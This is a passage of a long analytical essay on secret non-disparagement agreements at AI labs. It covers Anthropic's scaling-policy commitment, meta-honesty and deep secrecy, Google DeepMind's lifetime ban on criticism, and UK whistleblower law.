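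A critic of Anthropic later claimed that an unnamed employee had objected to the non-disparagement agreement and that the company had refused to change it. If so, Anthropic can't attribute the clause entirely to an unread template. A LessWrong user called kave thought this distinction was crucial. Kave thought it would be somewhat less bad if a lawyer had put the terms in a first draft and no employee had ever objected, but quite bad if Anthropic's leaders had asked for the clause or had insisted on keeping it when someone wanted it removed.

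Nanda's agreement gives a little evidence on this. He asked for two exceptions to the secrecy clause and got them, so someone acting for Anthropic must have looked at the clause and agreed to amend it. They may have considered only whom he needed to tell, not why he should have to hide the non-disparagement clause from everyone else.

Another commenter accepted that a company could reasonably pay someone not to complain about being fired, but thought a much more limited contract would be enough. Under it, the employee could say openly that she had been paid not to complain, and could still criticise the company years later on the basis of public information. The contract would still protect the company from a one-sided public argument over her dismissal.

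The company would lose something if former employees could disclose the clause, because one who says "they paid me not to complain" makes people wonder what she would have complained about. But if the clause is as routine as its defenders believe, the company can explain that everyone who takes severance signs it, and people will not infer much from one signature. The company would mainly lose the ability to let people think she freely chose to stay silent, and it's hard to see why it should be entitled to that.

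### The written commitment

McCandlish had described a change of practice, which Anthropic could have reversed without telling anyone. On 15 October 2024 the company made a more formal commitment in a new version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. It promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about Anthropic. If it offered an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause would not prevent them from raising safety concerns, "nor will it preclude disclosure of the existence of that clause".

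This commitment is still in place after a major revision. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of the policy, effective 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. That version dropped the company's earlier promise to keep its models' risks acceptably low whatever its competitors did. But version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, repeats both sentences about employee agreements word for word.

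The commitment allows some non-disparagement clauses. Under the written policy, Anthropic could pay someone not to criticise its prices or its treatment of staff. People sometimes describe Anthropic's position as ruling out such clauses altogether. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies, credits Anthropic with publicly renouncing them in severance agreements in July 2024.

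Some criticism would be hard to classify. If a former employee wanted to say that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken a safety law, Anthropic might call this a political complaint rather than a safety concern. The policy leaves such judgements to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out. The former employee would have a good argument that a ban vague enough to make her hesitate "could impede or discourage" her, which the first sentence forbids.

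The second sentence is too loosely drafted. It says that the non-disparagement clause will not prevent disclosure, but such clauses seldom do. In Nanda's agreement, a separate confidentiality clause created the secrecy. A lawyer reading the sentence very literally could argue that Anthropic could use the same pair of clauses again without breaking its word. The company surely did not mean this, given what McCandlish had said in July, and it could remove the doubt by promising that *nothing* in its agreements will prevent people from disclosing a non-disparagement clause.

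Because the commitment is part of the policy, staff can report a breach of it through the same channel as any other breach. In the July discussion, an Anthropic employee said that reports went through an outside platform, which people could use anonymously, even after leaving the company. By default, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was McCandlish at the time. People could instead report to the board, where Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, handled the reports. Another participant said he would want the option of reporting to a different board member, and the employee agreed to suggest it.

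Anthropic has since published its rules for these reports, as AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* noted in December 2025. Anthropic added more reporting channels in a March 2026 update. The July 2026 version of the scaling policy lets staff choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments.

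None of this gives former employees statutory protection. According to The Information, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the AI companies that have lobbied against bills to protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that such laws might let trade secrets out. However, in September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that protects some whistleblowers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

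The written promise works a little like a canary statement made by the company. Anthropic can withdraw it, but has committed to publishing each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and logging the changes, so anyone can check whether the two sentences are still in the policy. Checking the log alone may not be enough, because critics have accused Anthropic of dropping an earlier commitment, to plan for pauses in training, without listing the change.

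## Why hiding the agreement is worse than keeping a secret

Anthropic's written policy still allows some bans on criticism but no hidden ones, so it treats hiding a ban as a separate wrong. The reason isn't obvious, since companies routinely keep secrets and a ban on criticism does harm even when everyone knows about it. Yudkowsky's essay on meta-honesty helps explain why hiding a ban makes it worse, though the essay isn't about employment contracts.

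### Being honest about when one would mislead

Yudkowsky grew up with a simpler rule of never saying anything literally false, which he calls the wizard's code after a novel by Ursula K. Le Guin. According to *Meta-Honesty*, people can more readily believe someone they know keeps the rule, and the habit of checking each sentence helps her notice her own half-truths. But the rule requires quick thinking, since even "How are you?" needs an answer that is both polite and true. Yudkowsky would also lie to the Gestapo, so he can't claim to follow the rule without exception.

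Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule of meta-honesty allows only the lies an unusually honest person would tell, and requires complete honesty when someone asks in general terms which lies those are. He warns that being honest about which lies you would tell doesn't excuse telling lies an unusually honest person wouldn't, and that anyone who makes an exception should be willing to defend that kind of exception in public.

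An example shows why he wants complete honesty about the general policy. Suppose a friend asks him what he did last night, and he says he stayed at home. If she knows his policy, she can rule out a trip to the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that. She can also rule out a secret date, because he would have said that he couldn't tell her. But she can't rule out that he was hiding a marijuana seller from federal agents, since he would lie to protect someone's freedom. She can judge how far to trust his answers because she knows which lies he would tell, and she couldn't do that if he also lied about his policy.

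It is also easier to be completely honest about a policy than about particular events. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, could think of no realistic situation in which he would have to lie about his general policy, though a question about last night might force him to lie or betray someone. One of his sample answers about that policy is that he might state outright falsehoods to free a friend whom a corrupt government had unjustly imprisoned. This tells his friends a good deal about him and puts nobody in danger.

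Yudkowsky also leaves room for refusing to answer. Questioners aren't supposed to use hypothetical questions to extract facts, and someone who feels pressed can say that she "irrevocably worries" about the conversation. The questioner should then stop, and if he doesn't, she may lie. She should use the phrase even when she has nothing to hide, if someone who did would feel pressed. Otherwise, using it would reveal that she was hiding something.

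One of his examples is close to the position of a former lab employee who now evaluates AI models. He imagines that he robbed a bank during a temporary breakdown and nobody found out. He might try to keep this from the public, but he thinks he would have to tell the people he works with, if his reliability mattered directly to them, and give up certain positions of trust.

### Three questions for an evaluator

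Suppose Alice left a lab two years ago and now works for a private organisation that tests AI models. Her colleague Tom has to decide how much to rely on her opinion of the lab, so he asks her three questions. What she can truthfully say depends on what she signed.

| Tom's question | Ordinary NDA | Non-disparagement clause that she may disclose | Self-concealing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did you see? | "Some of it is confidential, but I can tell you what I think of them." | "I can give you some facts, but I can't criticise them." | Praise, neutral facts or no comment, with no hint that she has left anything out |
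| Are you free to criticise the lab? | "Yes, as long as I don't reveal secrets." | "No, I promised not to." | "No" breaks the agreement and "yes" is false, so she has to avoid the question |
| Would you tell me if you were not? | "Yes, I'd never sign anything that stopped me." | "Yes, I just did." | "Not if I had promised to hide it" is true, but may give her away |

If Alice signed an ordinary NDA, Tom misses some facts but knows roughly which ones. One LessWrong user says on his profile that he signed an NDA covering research secrets around 2017, because DeepMind required one from guests who came to lunch at its London office. Readers can tell what he may be unable to discuss, and that the NDA probably doesn't affect his opinions much.

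The disclosable ban deprives Tom of more, because he loses Alice's criticism altogether. But once she has told him about the ban, he knows not to take comfort from her silence and can ask someone else, so he is no worse off than if he had never met her. Under the self-concealing agreement he may be worse off than that, because he will probably take her bland remarks as mild reassurance. The answer "No, I promised not to" would correct him, and of the three agreements, only this one forbids it.

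Tom's third question is about Alice's general policy, and Yudkowsky thinks people should always answer questions of that kind honestly. She can say that she would keep a promise to hide such an agreement without disclosing the terms of any contract. Tom would then know that he can infer little from her silence. But most people who are free would simply say so, and he would therefore probably also guess why she hadn't.

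The agreement that Nanda made public in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* would have restricted Alice even more, because it would also have forbidden her to reveal that it existed. Its exceptions allowed reports to the authorities, but they would not have let her warn a colleague.

### Secrets people know about, and secrets they don't

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) explains a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 and that fits these cases. A secret is shallow if the person it is kept from knows or suspects that someone is withholding something, and deep if she has no idea. Suppose an employee knows that her boss held a meeting last week about her performance. She doesn't know what anyone said, but she can ask, or start looking for another job. If she has never heard of the meeting, she won't know to do either.

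Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust. She thought a victim who also had a plausible claim to the information has a stronger case that the secret amounts to fraud. If Alice is allowed to disclose that she is banned from criticism, the ban becomes a shallow secret as soon as Tom asks about it, whereas a self-concealing agreement is designed to stay a deep secret even after he asks.

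It is less clear that Tom has a claim to the information. Scheppele was mainly concerned with people who deal with each other directly, such as parties to a contract, and Tom has no contract with the lab. An engineer with a job offer from the lab has a better claim, because she is deciding whether to sign a contract with the company hiding the ban and may have to accept the same ban when she leaves. People who only read about the lab in a newspaper have a weaker claim.

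Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. A secret usually gets shallower as more people hear of it, because any of them might leak it or object to it. OpenAI's exit terms were an exception. Hundreds of people may have known about them, but outsiders didn't find out for years because almost everyone who knew had promised not to tell.

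Some secrets work only if they are deep. Pozen's example is a surprise birthday party, which is ruined if the guest of honour suspects anything. But she would be glad to have been fooled, while Tom would probably be angry.

Political theorists have made a similar argument about governments. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued in 1996 that citizens can challenge a shallow secret, whereas a deep one leaves them at the mercy of the officials who keep it. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Thompson argued that even when a policy works only if it is secret, the public should be able to debate the decision to keep it secret, which theorists call second-order publicity. For example, the police can hide where their unmarked cars are, as long as voters know about the cars and can object to their use.

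A lab could meet the same standard by publishing the contracts it routinely asks people to sign, while keeping its training methods secret. Thompson's argument applies only partly to labs, which owe the public less than governments do. It applies best when a lab asks outsiders to trust that its employees would speak up if something went wrong. Courts and governments also sometimes hide the existence of their orders, but a judge may review the reasons, whereas a company that hides a ban on criticism decides for itself whether the secrecy is justified.

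Immanuel Kant proposed a test that supports the same conclusion: an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test applies to the principle, not the action, so it can allow actual secrets. A lab could announce "We keep our training methods from competitors" and go on doing so. But if it announced "We pay people to keep quiet and make them hide it, so that you will think they have no complaints", the plan would fail because people would stop drawing that conclusion. The lab would no doubt describe its principle as keeping severance terms private, but that doesn't explain why it has to hide the ban on criticism.

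Habryka kept a shallow secret when he accused Anthropic of using concealed clauses, because he said openly that he was withholding his evidence. When someone asked how many times he thought Anthropic had done this, he said that answering would reveal too much confidential information. When another reader asked whether his source had been under a contract not to tell him, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality and "glommarization". His readers couldn't check his claim, but they knew they couldn't, so they could give it less weight.

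In an earlier LessWrong discussion about severance terms at the start-up Wave, someone who had mediated several disputes in confidence asked Habryka whether he considered this a betrayal. Habryka said that accepting confidentiality was fine. He would feel betrayed only if the mediator had promised to say only positive things about one side, had also promised to hide that promise, and had left him with a mistaken impression on an important decision.

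### Whether the agreement makes people lie

Habryka also said in that discussion that a secret ban on criticism basically forces people to lie when someone asks what they think of the company, because they can neither criticise it nor say that there is something they can't discuss. A former Wave employee replied that he would just not talk about his time there, rather than say selectively positive things. He was right that a careful signer could do this without saying anything false. Habryka's claim was therefore too strong, since a self-concealing agreement compels silence but not lying.

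She can still mislead people effectively. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a 2019 reply to Yudkowsky, points out that the ambiguity of ordinary language limits how much a rule against literal falsehood can achieve. If Tom asks whether Alice is free to criticise the lab and she answers "I've never had any trouble with them", she may be telling the truth, but he will hear it as a yes.

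People also tend to judge their own silence more kindly than others do. "The surprising costs of silence", whose abstract Yudkowsky quotes, reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants. Those deciding what to say often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a well-meant lie, while those on the receiving end often thought the lie more ethical, because they cared more about whether the deception helped or harmed them. The experiments dealt with well-meant deception, so they don't show that Tom would rather Alice lied to him. But they suggest that how Alice feels about her silence is a poor guide to how he would feel if he found out.

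In her book *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok counted silence among the ways of deceiving people. But she judged secrecy less severely than lying. According to Kirkus Reviews, she began *Lying* by assuming that lying is wrong on its face, whereas she began *Secrets* (1982) by accepting that secrecy can be good or bad. Bok thought secrecy guards intimacy and creativity, but also that secret practices protect some people's liberty at the expense of others' and tend to spread.

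This supports treating a self-concealing agreement differently from an ordinary NDA. A lab that hides a training method may only be protecting its work. If it also makes Alice's silence look voluntary, her silence misleads Tom much as a lie would. This kind of secrecy also spreads, as Bok feared. For example, OpenAI's agreement let a signer tell her husband, but he then had to hide it from their friends too.

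### Refusing to answer everyone

Alice might try to avoid misleading Tom by giving a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny, to anyone who asks whether she is under a secret agreement. Yudkowsky thinks this works for some narrow subjects, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons or who wrote an anonymous document. It doesn't work for "What did you do last night?", because someone who might ever need to hide the answer would also have to refuse to answer after every ordinary evening. A question about secret contracts seems narrow enough to make the strategy possible.

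But Alice has to start refusing to say whether she is free to speak before she has anything to hide. If she has always told friends that she is, and first refuses to say so in the week she leaves the lab, they will guess that she has signed an agreement. To start early enough, she would have to know that such agreements exist, and according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had kept even many of its current employees from realising this.

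Alice also needs people without such an agreement to refuse to answer. Suppose 100 people have left the lab, 20 of them are bound, and all 20 refuse to say whether they are. If only 4 of the 80 free people also refuse, then 20 of the 24 who refuse are bound, and Tom can be 83% confident that Alice is bound. If 40 of the free people refuse, the figure falls to 33%. It falls to 20%, the share Tom would have assumed before asking, only if all 80 refuse.

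Yudkowsky suggests that honest people could sometimes be evasive at random, to protect others who have something to hide. If one in ten people not bound by an agreement refused to say whether they were, a refusal would still mean a 71% chance that the person was bound.

People who never signed a secret agreement have little reason to go along with the Glomar strategy. Under the canary proposal they would announce that they were free to speak, but under this one they would refuse to say whether they had signed. An evaluator who never signed anything wants people to trust her work, and she would be giving up that trust to protect the secrecy of an agreement that should probably not exist. If everyone did cooperate, the company would also benefit, because outsiders could no longer find out who was bound.

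Alice would also have to refuse a much wider range of questions. If she praises the lab when she thinks well of it and says "no comment" when she doesn't, Tom will soon learn what "no comment" means. So she would have to withhold praise too, as the former Wave employee said he would. Someone who has moved to another industry can do this fairly easily, but Alice's job is to give opinions about AI labs.

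So Alice can still follow Yudkowsky's rule under a self-concealing agreement if she avoids lying, describes her policy honestly in general terms, and refuses to answer questions that come too close to the facts. But she can't tell the people to whom the agreement directly matters, as he thought he would owe it to his colleagues to do after the bank robbery. She can only take the other option he mentioned, which is to give up the position of trust.

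### What the signer and the company are each to blame for

In the Wave case, Habryka was angry mostly at the company. Another participant replied that the signers deserved some of the blame, since they and the company had both gained from a bargain that harmed other people, such as those deciding whether to work there. This is fair, but a company can take its time drafting the clause with a lawyer and use it for everyone, while an employee usually sees it once, just after losing her job.

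Two people who had left Wave described how they handled the agreement. One noticed the ban and objected, but was told to raise it with someone else. As far as he could reconstruct from his emails, he then ran out of time and signed. The other got the company to let her mention the agreement and to limit the ban to public statements. She said she would not have signed otherwise, although there was nothing she especially wanted to say. She gave much of the credit to her mother, a lawyer who had taught her to read what she signed, and to savings that let her risk the severance. She advised people to get into a position "where virtue is cheap", but recognised that not everyone can.

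She also thought that whoever negotiated with her could probably change one person's agreement without the founders hearing of it. If so, a company can keep using a clause that several employees have objected to, even though its leaders never decided to keep it. This makes bad faith less likely, but the leaders are still responsible for what the company asks people to sign.

Alice's responsibility depends less on her signature than on what she does afterwards. If she never discusses the lab, she misleads few people. But if she recommends it to job-seekers or accepts work evaluating its models, she invites people to rely on her while knowing a good reason for caution that they don't. She can turn down that work without saying why, and she can ask the lab to release her, as Nanda successfully asked Anthropic. If she does neither, she shares the blame for misleading Tom, though the company alone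 is to blame for preventing him from learning the truth by asking her.

### If everyone expects such clauses

A co-founder of Wave thought Habryka was overreacting. He estimated that about 75% of the larger companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator had similar severance templates, so nobody should be surprised that a particular company did. If listeners knew how common these templates were, concealment would do much less harm, because Tom would already discount what people said about a company that had paid them severance.

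Many people evidently did not know about the custom. Habryka had talked about Wave for dozens of hours over the years and recommended that people work there, without suspecting a ban. Even someone who knew about the custom would not have guessed OpenAI's terms, which were much harsher.

Knowing the custom also tells Tom little about Alice. Pozen observes that hardly any secret is deep when described generally enough. Every employee knows that her boss will assess her performance at some point, but she may not know about last week's meeting. Similarly, Tom may know that many companies ban criticism without knowing whether Alice signed such a ban, or whether hers lasts for life.

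If listeners assumed that everyone was bound, they would discount former employees' praise even for a lab that had never silenced anyone. If they assume that nobody is bound, as most did before 2024, a lab that silences its critics looks better than one that lets them speak. Labs that don't use these bans can get proper credit only if people can find out which labs do.

The Wave discussion also shows that permission to disclose is not enough by itself. The former employee who had won the right to mention her agreement had probably talked to Habryka about the company, but she never thought to mention the agreement because she considered it standard and it didn't limit what she could say in private. Unlike someone bound to keep such an agreement secret, though, she could have told him about it if he had asked.

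### Keeping a promise the company should not have asked for

One reader of Habryka's accusation against Anthropic worried that his source might have broken a contract by telling him. The reader opposed what Anthropic was doing, but still wanted people to be able to trust each other's promises to keep secrets. Al Majalla's *Just and Unjust Leaks* takes a similar view of government employees, who agree to obey secrecy rules and whose colleagues rely on them to do so. They should break that promise if the enterprise is clearly illegal or monstrously immoral, but not merely because they disagree with it. Few complaints about an AI lab would meet that standard.

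Alice should therefore usually keep her promise, at least until she can get the lab to release her. But that doesn't mean the lab was entitled to ask for it. The more seriously she takes promises, the better the ban works on her, and the more her honest opinion would have been worth to Tom. *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* argues that a promise to keep state secrets can become almost part of a person's identity, because people take pride in being trusted with them. People who have worked on a lab's most sensitive projects might well feel something similar.

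Her promise to the lab also doesn't cancel what she owes other people. Suppose Alice has promised a friend not to tell anyone that his car has faulty brakes. She may be justified in keeping quiet while the car stays in his garage. But if he puts it up for sale, the promise doesn't excuse her recommending it to a buyer.

Some OpenAI signers, including Barnes and Hilton, thought they had promised much less than the critics feared. If Alice reads her agreement this way, she may sincerely tell Tom that she is free to criticise the lab, and she may be right. But he would be relying on her private interpretation of a contract that he doesn't know exists. Secrecy also makes it harder for signers to discover that they have misread the agreement. Hilton's public disagreement with the LessWrong post about what "interfere" meant was possible only because the text had come out.

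### When secrecy protects the employee

A person who has lost her job may not want her next employer to know why she left or that she took severance, and she may not want to start rumours. One LessWrong commenter observed that saying "I would like to comment, but I have a legal agreement that I won't" often amounts to making the criticism outright.

These are good reasons to let her keep the agreement private if she wants to, but they don't justify forbidding her to mention it. A contract could bar only the company from revealing the agreement, which would give her all of this protection and still let her answer Tom's question.

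Forced silence can also hurt the people who have to keep it, because others sometimes take it as a sign of guilt. Another LessWrong user had thought an organisation's silence about accusations against it suggested that the accusations were true. He then read that its staff might be under an agreement not to discuss the matter, and said he had not heard of one before.

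## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism in British contracts

Some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain had also promised never to criticise their employer, even after they left. But they had the text from the start and seem to have been free to tell people about it. The public still heard nothing about the ban until October 2026, and some of the people it bound had not noticed it.

### How the clause came out

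Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to question her role when she learned of Project Nimbus, which supplies Israel's military with AI tools. In April 2026 Google announced a contract for classified AI work with the Pentagon. The next day she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday.

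Liguori's last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). On 21 October she told the BBC why she had resigned, and added that "in principle" she was not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She objected mainly to military contracts that the press had already covered, and said they made her ashamed to work at Google. An ordinary NDA would not have prohibited this criticism, because it reveals no secrets.

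Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had quit earlier that month, also over Google's military work. On the day of Liguori's interview, he posted on X the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and contained no exemption for protected disclosures. According to IBTimes UK, he also said he had raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

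People may have overlooked the ban partly because the document was called a confidentiality agreement. Someone who signs one expects to promise to keep secrets, much as OpenAI's staff would have expected a "general release" to deal with legal claims. The date is harder to excuse, because Google had good reason to check its own contracts. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly gave up similar terms, and the Right to Warn letter asked all AI companies to do the same.

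After Liguori's interview, current staff in Britain checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of staff discussed it on an internal messaging platform. The Washington Post reviewed one contract, in which the ban continued after the employee left and had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Nobody has published how many people the clause binds. For scale, Fortune (2026) reported in May that about 1,000 staff were tied to DeepMind's London office.

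### A ban that people could read

The agreement probably contained an ordinary non-disparagement clause and did not forbid its own disclosure. None of the news reports mentions a duty to keep the clause secret, and Kirsch is not reported to have complained of one. Such a duty could still have been in a different paragraph, as it was in Nanda's agreement with Anthropic. But two former employees described the clause in public, dozens of current ones discussed it where managers could see, and there is no report of Google accusing any of them of revealing confidential terms.

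If so, Alice, the evaluator in the earlier example, could have told her colleague Tom that she had promised not to criticise Google. She would have had to state this neutrally, because a post attacking the clause would itself be criticism of Google and so might break the promise.

Once Liguori had spoken, others could easily check her claim by opening their own DeepMind contracts. The public learned the details of OpenAI's terms from leaked documents and from Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign. This difference is due partly to secrecy and partly to timing. DeepMind's staff received the clause while they were being hired or still working there, but OpenAI's staff usually saw theirs only as they left. If OpenAI had put its secret ban in every employment contract, current staff could at least have confirmed among themselves that it existed.

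Permission to disclose a ban doesn't help much if nobody thinks about the ban. DeepMind's British contracts had already drawn public criticism in 2025 over other terms. According to TechSpot, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, complained that noncompete clauses and long notice periods could keep AI developers from joining a competitor for up to a year. He wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about how to escape their notice periods.

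Few people plan to denounce their employer, so most may never read a non-disparagement clause. Many do plan to work for a competitor, so they find out about a noncompete clause when they look for their next job.

If Tom had asked Alice in September whether she was free to criticise Google, she might have said yes and believed it. He would have been misinformed, but less badly than if she had known about the ban and hidden it. A clause she didn't know about couldn't deter her, so he would still have been right about what her silence meant.

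### What Google changed

On 30 October, nine days after the BBC interview, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires and removed "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". Google did not change existing contracts or say whether it would.

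Like OpenAI's promise not to enforce its agreement, the executive's statement describes what the company intends to do. Spider's Web points out that this is not the same as deleting the term from a signed contract. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports that staff want Google to delete the term, which would give them a clear legal guarantee.

Google can lift the ban without getting employees to agree to new terms, which can be slow, because it only needs to give up a right. Under English law, a company can bind itself by deed without receiving anything in return, so one short deed could release every current and former employee, including people who left years ago and can't read Google's internal messages.

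Google says it "recently" changed the terms for new hires, but it is unclear whether it did so before or after the protest. If the change came first, Google had already decided it could manage without a lifetime ban, yet it kept the ban for everyone who had signed. If the change followed the protest, Google has still not explained why people who joined a year earlier should have less freedom. Nanda raised the same objection with Anthropic in 2024.

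New hires still may not criticise Google while they work there, and the executive's promise did not cover current staff either. A ban during employment is easier to defend than a lifetime ban, because employees already owe their employer some loyalty under English law, and few companies would keep paying someone who attacked them in the press. But the people now building DeepMind's newest models know the most about them, and outsiders will hear their criticisms only after they leave.

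### What section 43J protects

Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids the ban to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This covers former workers too, and applies even if the contract doesn't mention it. The missing exemption that Kirsch complained about therefore doesn't take away anyone's rights, but it makes people less likely to know about them. Nanda's agreement with Anthropic, though secret, did spell out these rights.

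The words "to the extent" matter because section 43J does not affect the rest of the clause. A worker is protected only if she discloses information that she reasonably believes points to one of the failures listed in the Act. An opinion alone does not qualify. The failure can be in another country, which is important for staff worried about foreign wars. But she has no protection if disclosing the information is a crime, as it might be if the information were an official secret.

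The Act also sets different conditions depending on whom she tells.

| Whom she tells | What the Act requires, besides a qualifying subject |
|---|---|
| Her employer | Nothing more |
| A lawyer, to get legal advice | Nothing more |
| A regulator on an official list | She reasonably believes that the matter falls within the regulator's remit and that what she says is substantially true |
| A journalist, or anyone else | She reasonably believes that what she says is substantially true, she isn't acting for personal gain, and it is reasonable to tell this person. Unless the failure is exceptionally serious, she must also have told her employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up |

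An employee worried about AI may find the third route difficult because Britain has no single AI regulator to receive her report. If she goes to the press instead, she must meet the strictest conditions.

Liguori's remark that she felt ashamed to work at Google is an opinion, so section 43J probably does not protect it. Kirsch has a better argument for his statement to the BBC, reported in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI. That is information, and he could argue that it tends to show a danger to people's lives. Google could answer that the contract allows only lawful uses and restricts autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. Kirsch would also have to justify going to a broadcaster. His disclosure in September might not help, since by his account it concerned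 the clause and not the Pentagon.

Warnings about future AI systems raise another difficulty. The Act covers a danger that has already arisen, exists now or is "likely". Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that her lab's next model will cause a catastrophe. She could argue that a 10% chance of mass death is already a danger. The lab could reply that an event with a 10% chance of happening isn't likely. Before speaking, she would have to guess which argument a tribunal would accept.

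### Why a clause that may be void still frightens people

One of the employees who spoke to the Post doubted that the ban was enforceable and said that, if it wasn't, Google's reason for having it was "to basically intimidate people", as quoted by NDTV. This may be unfair to Google. Companies often keep old terms because nobody has reviewed them. Section 43J also protects only some kinds of criticism, so Google's lawyers may have believed that the ban was valid for the rest.

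The employee has a stronger point about the clause's effect. Suppose a former researcher wants to publish an article about Google's safety work. She thinks there is only a 5% chance that Google will sue, and she expects to win if it does, but defending herself would still leave her £50,000 out of pocket. On average, the article costs her £2,500 and earns her nothing. She takes all the risk for an article that mostly benefits its readers. A lawyer could tell her that the clause is probably void, but she would have to pay for that advice too, and some risk would remain.

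Kirsch went further and wrote on X that staff were scared to speak out about AI safety and warfare "because their employment contracts prohibit them from publicly criticising the company" (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Fear of the clause can't be the whole explanation, since some staff found it only after Liguori's interview. Liguori talked about retaliation and damage to people's careers, and told the BBC, "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak." Her account fits Barnes's view that informal pressure silences more people than contracts do.

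Now that everyone knows about the clause, it may deter more people than it used to. In the earlier example, an outsider thought there was a 50% chance of serious grounds for criticism, and each of ten insiders had a 40% chance of speaking up if those grounds existed and they felt free to talk. Suppose all ten have signed DeepMind's clause, but each has only a 10% chance of knowing about it, and those who know obey it. If all ten stay silent, the outsider's estimate falls to about 1%, so their silence is nearly as reassuring as if they had signed nothing. Suppose instead that all ten have learned about the clause from a news story, and each has a 50% chance of deciding to obey it. Their silence then lowers the outsider's estimate from 50% to only about 10%.

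Exposing a forgotten ban can therefore make insiders' silence harder to interpret until the company removes the ban. A promise not to enforce it helps only as far as insiders believe the promise. Such clauses are still worth exposing, because any employee might come across hers just as she is about to speak, but exposure makes it more urgent for Google to amend the contracts it has already signed.

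The ban didn't stop Liguori and Kirsch from criticising Google, but both felt strongly enough to give up their jobs. A colleague with a milder complaint, such as that a safety test was less thorough than the company implied, might not think it worth breaking a contract over. The public would then hear mainly from the angriest people, and might wrongly conclude that everyone else was content.

### Google's answer that staff can speak internally

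Google says it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It told the BBC that employees have "dedicated channels" for raising concerns safely and that it has strict policies against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. A good internal channel can be the best way to get a problem fixed, so an engineer who finds a fault in a model should usually report it internally before she tells a newspaper. Section 43J's conditions also encourage her to do so.

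There is a fair case for not treating every employee's complaint as a public matter. Spider's Web observes that criticising an employer doesn't make someone an impartial judge. An employee may have misjudged the risk, not know the whole business context, or disagree with a decision that the company is entitled to make. But these are reasons for readers to check the criticism and for Google to answer it, rather than reasons to ban it. Without the ban, Google could still protect its trade secrets through the ordinary duty of confidentiality.

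Internal channels also can't inform anyone outside the company. "The public wants to know and deserves to know," one of the employees told the Post, adding that this was often the only way people learned about the harms of AI. Management decides whether a concern has merit and need not tell anyone else that somebody raised it. In April about 600 employees signed a petition asking Google's leaders to stay out of classified military work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign a deal for such work. Google signed one anyway, and he resigned in June.

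Google was free to reject the petition, and the rejection doesn't prove that the channels are a sham. The clause is a fairer test of the channels, because Google could have removed it easily. Kirsch says he challenged it through a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed. Google may already have been rewriting its terms for new hires by then, but if so, it apparently hadn't told him.

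## Court and government orders that may not be mentioned

Under American and English law, an official or a judge can sometimes order someone to keep quiet and also forbid them to mention the order. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote similar terms into their contracts. If this kind of secrecy can ever be justified, it is most likely to be in these official cases, because lives or criminal investigations may depend on it. Legislators and judges have also had to set conditions for allowing it, which can be compared with what the labs did.

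### Letters from the FBI

In a national security letter, the FBI demands a customer's records, such as name, address and calls, from a phone or internet company. The FBI does not need a judge's approval to send one. It can also forbid the company to tell anyone that the letter exists, because a suspect who learns that the FBI wants his records may flee or change phones.

Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received one of these letters in 2004. At the time, the law banned disclosure in every case, gave him no procedure for challenging the ban, and did not say that he could consult a lawyer. He found lawyers anyway and sued under the name John Doe. In an anonymous 2007 article in The Washington Post, he wrote that he had to hide the case from his family and friends, and could not tell his girlfriend where he was going when he met his lawyers. By then the FBI had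 dropped its demand for the records but kept the ban. He could not identify himself until 2010, and a judge lifted the remaining restrictions in 2015.

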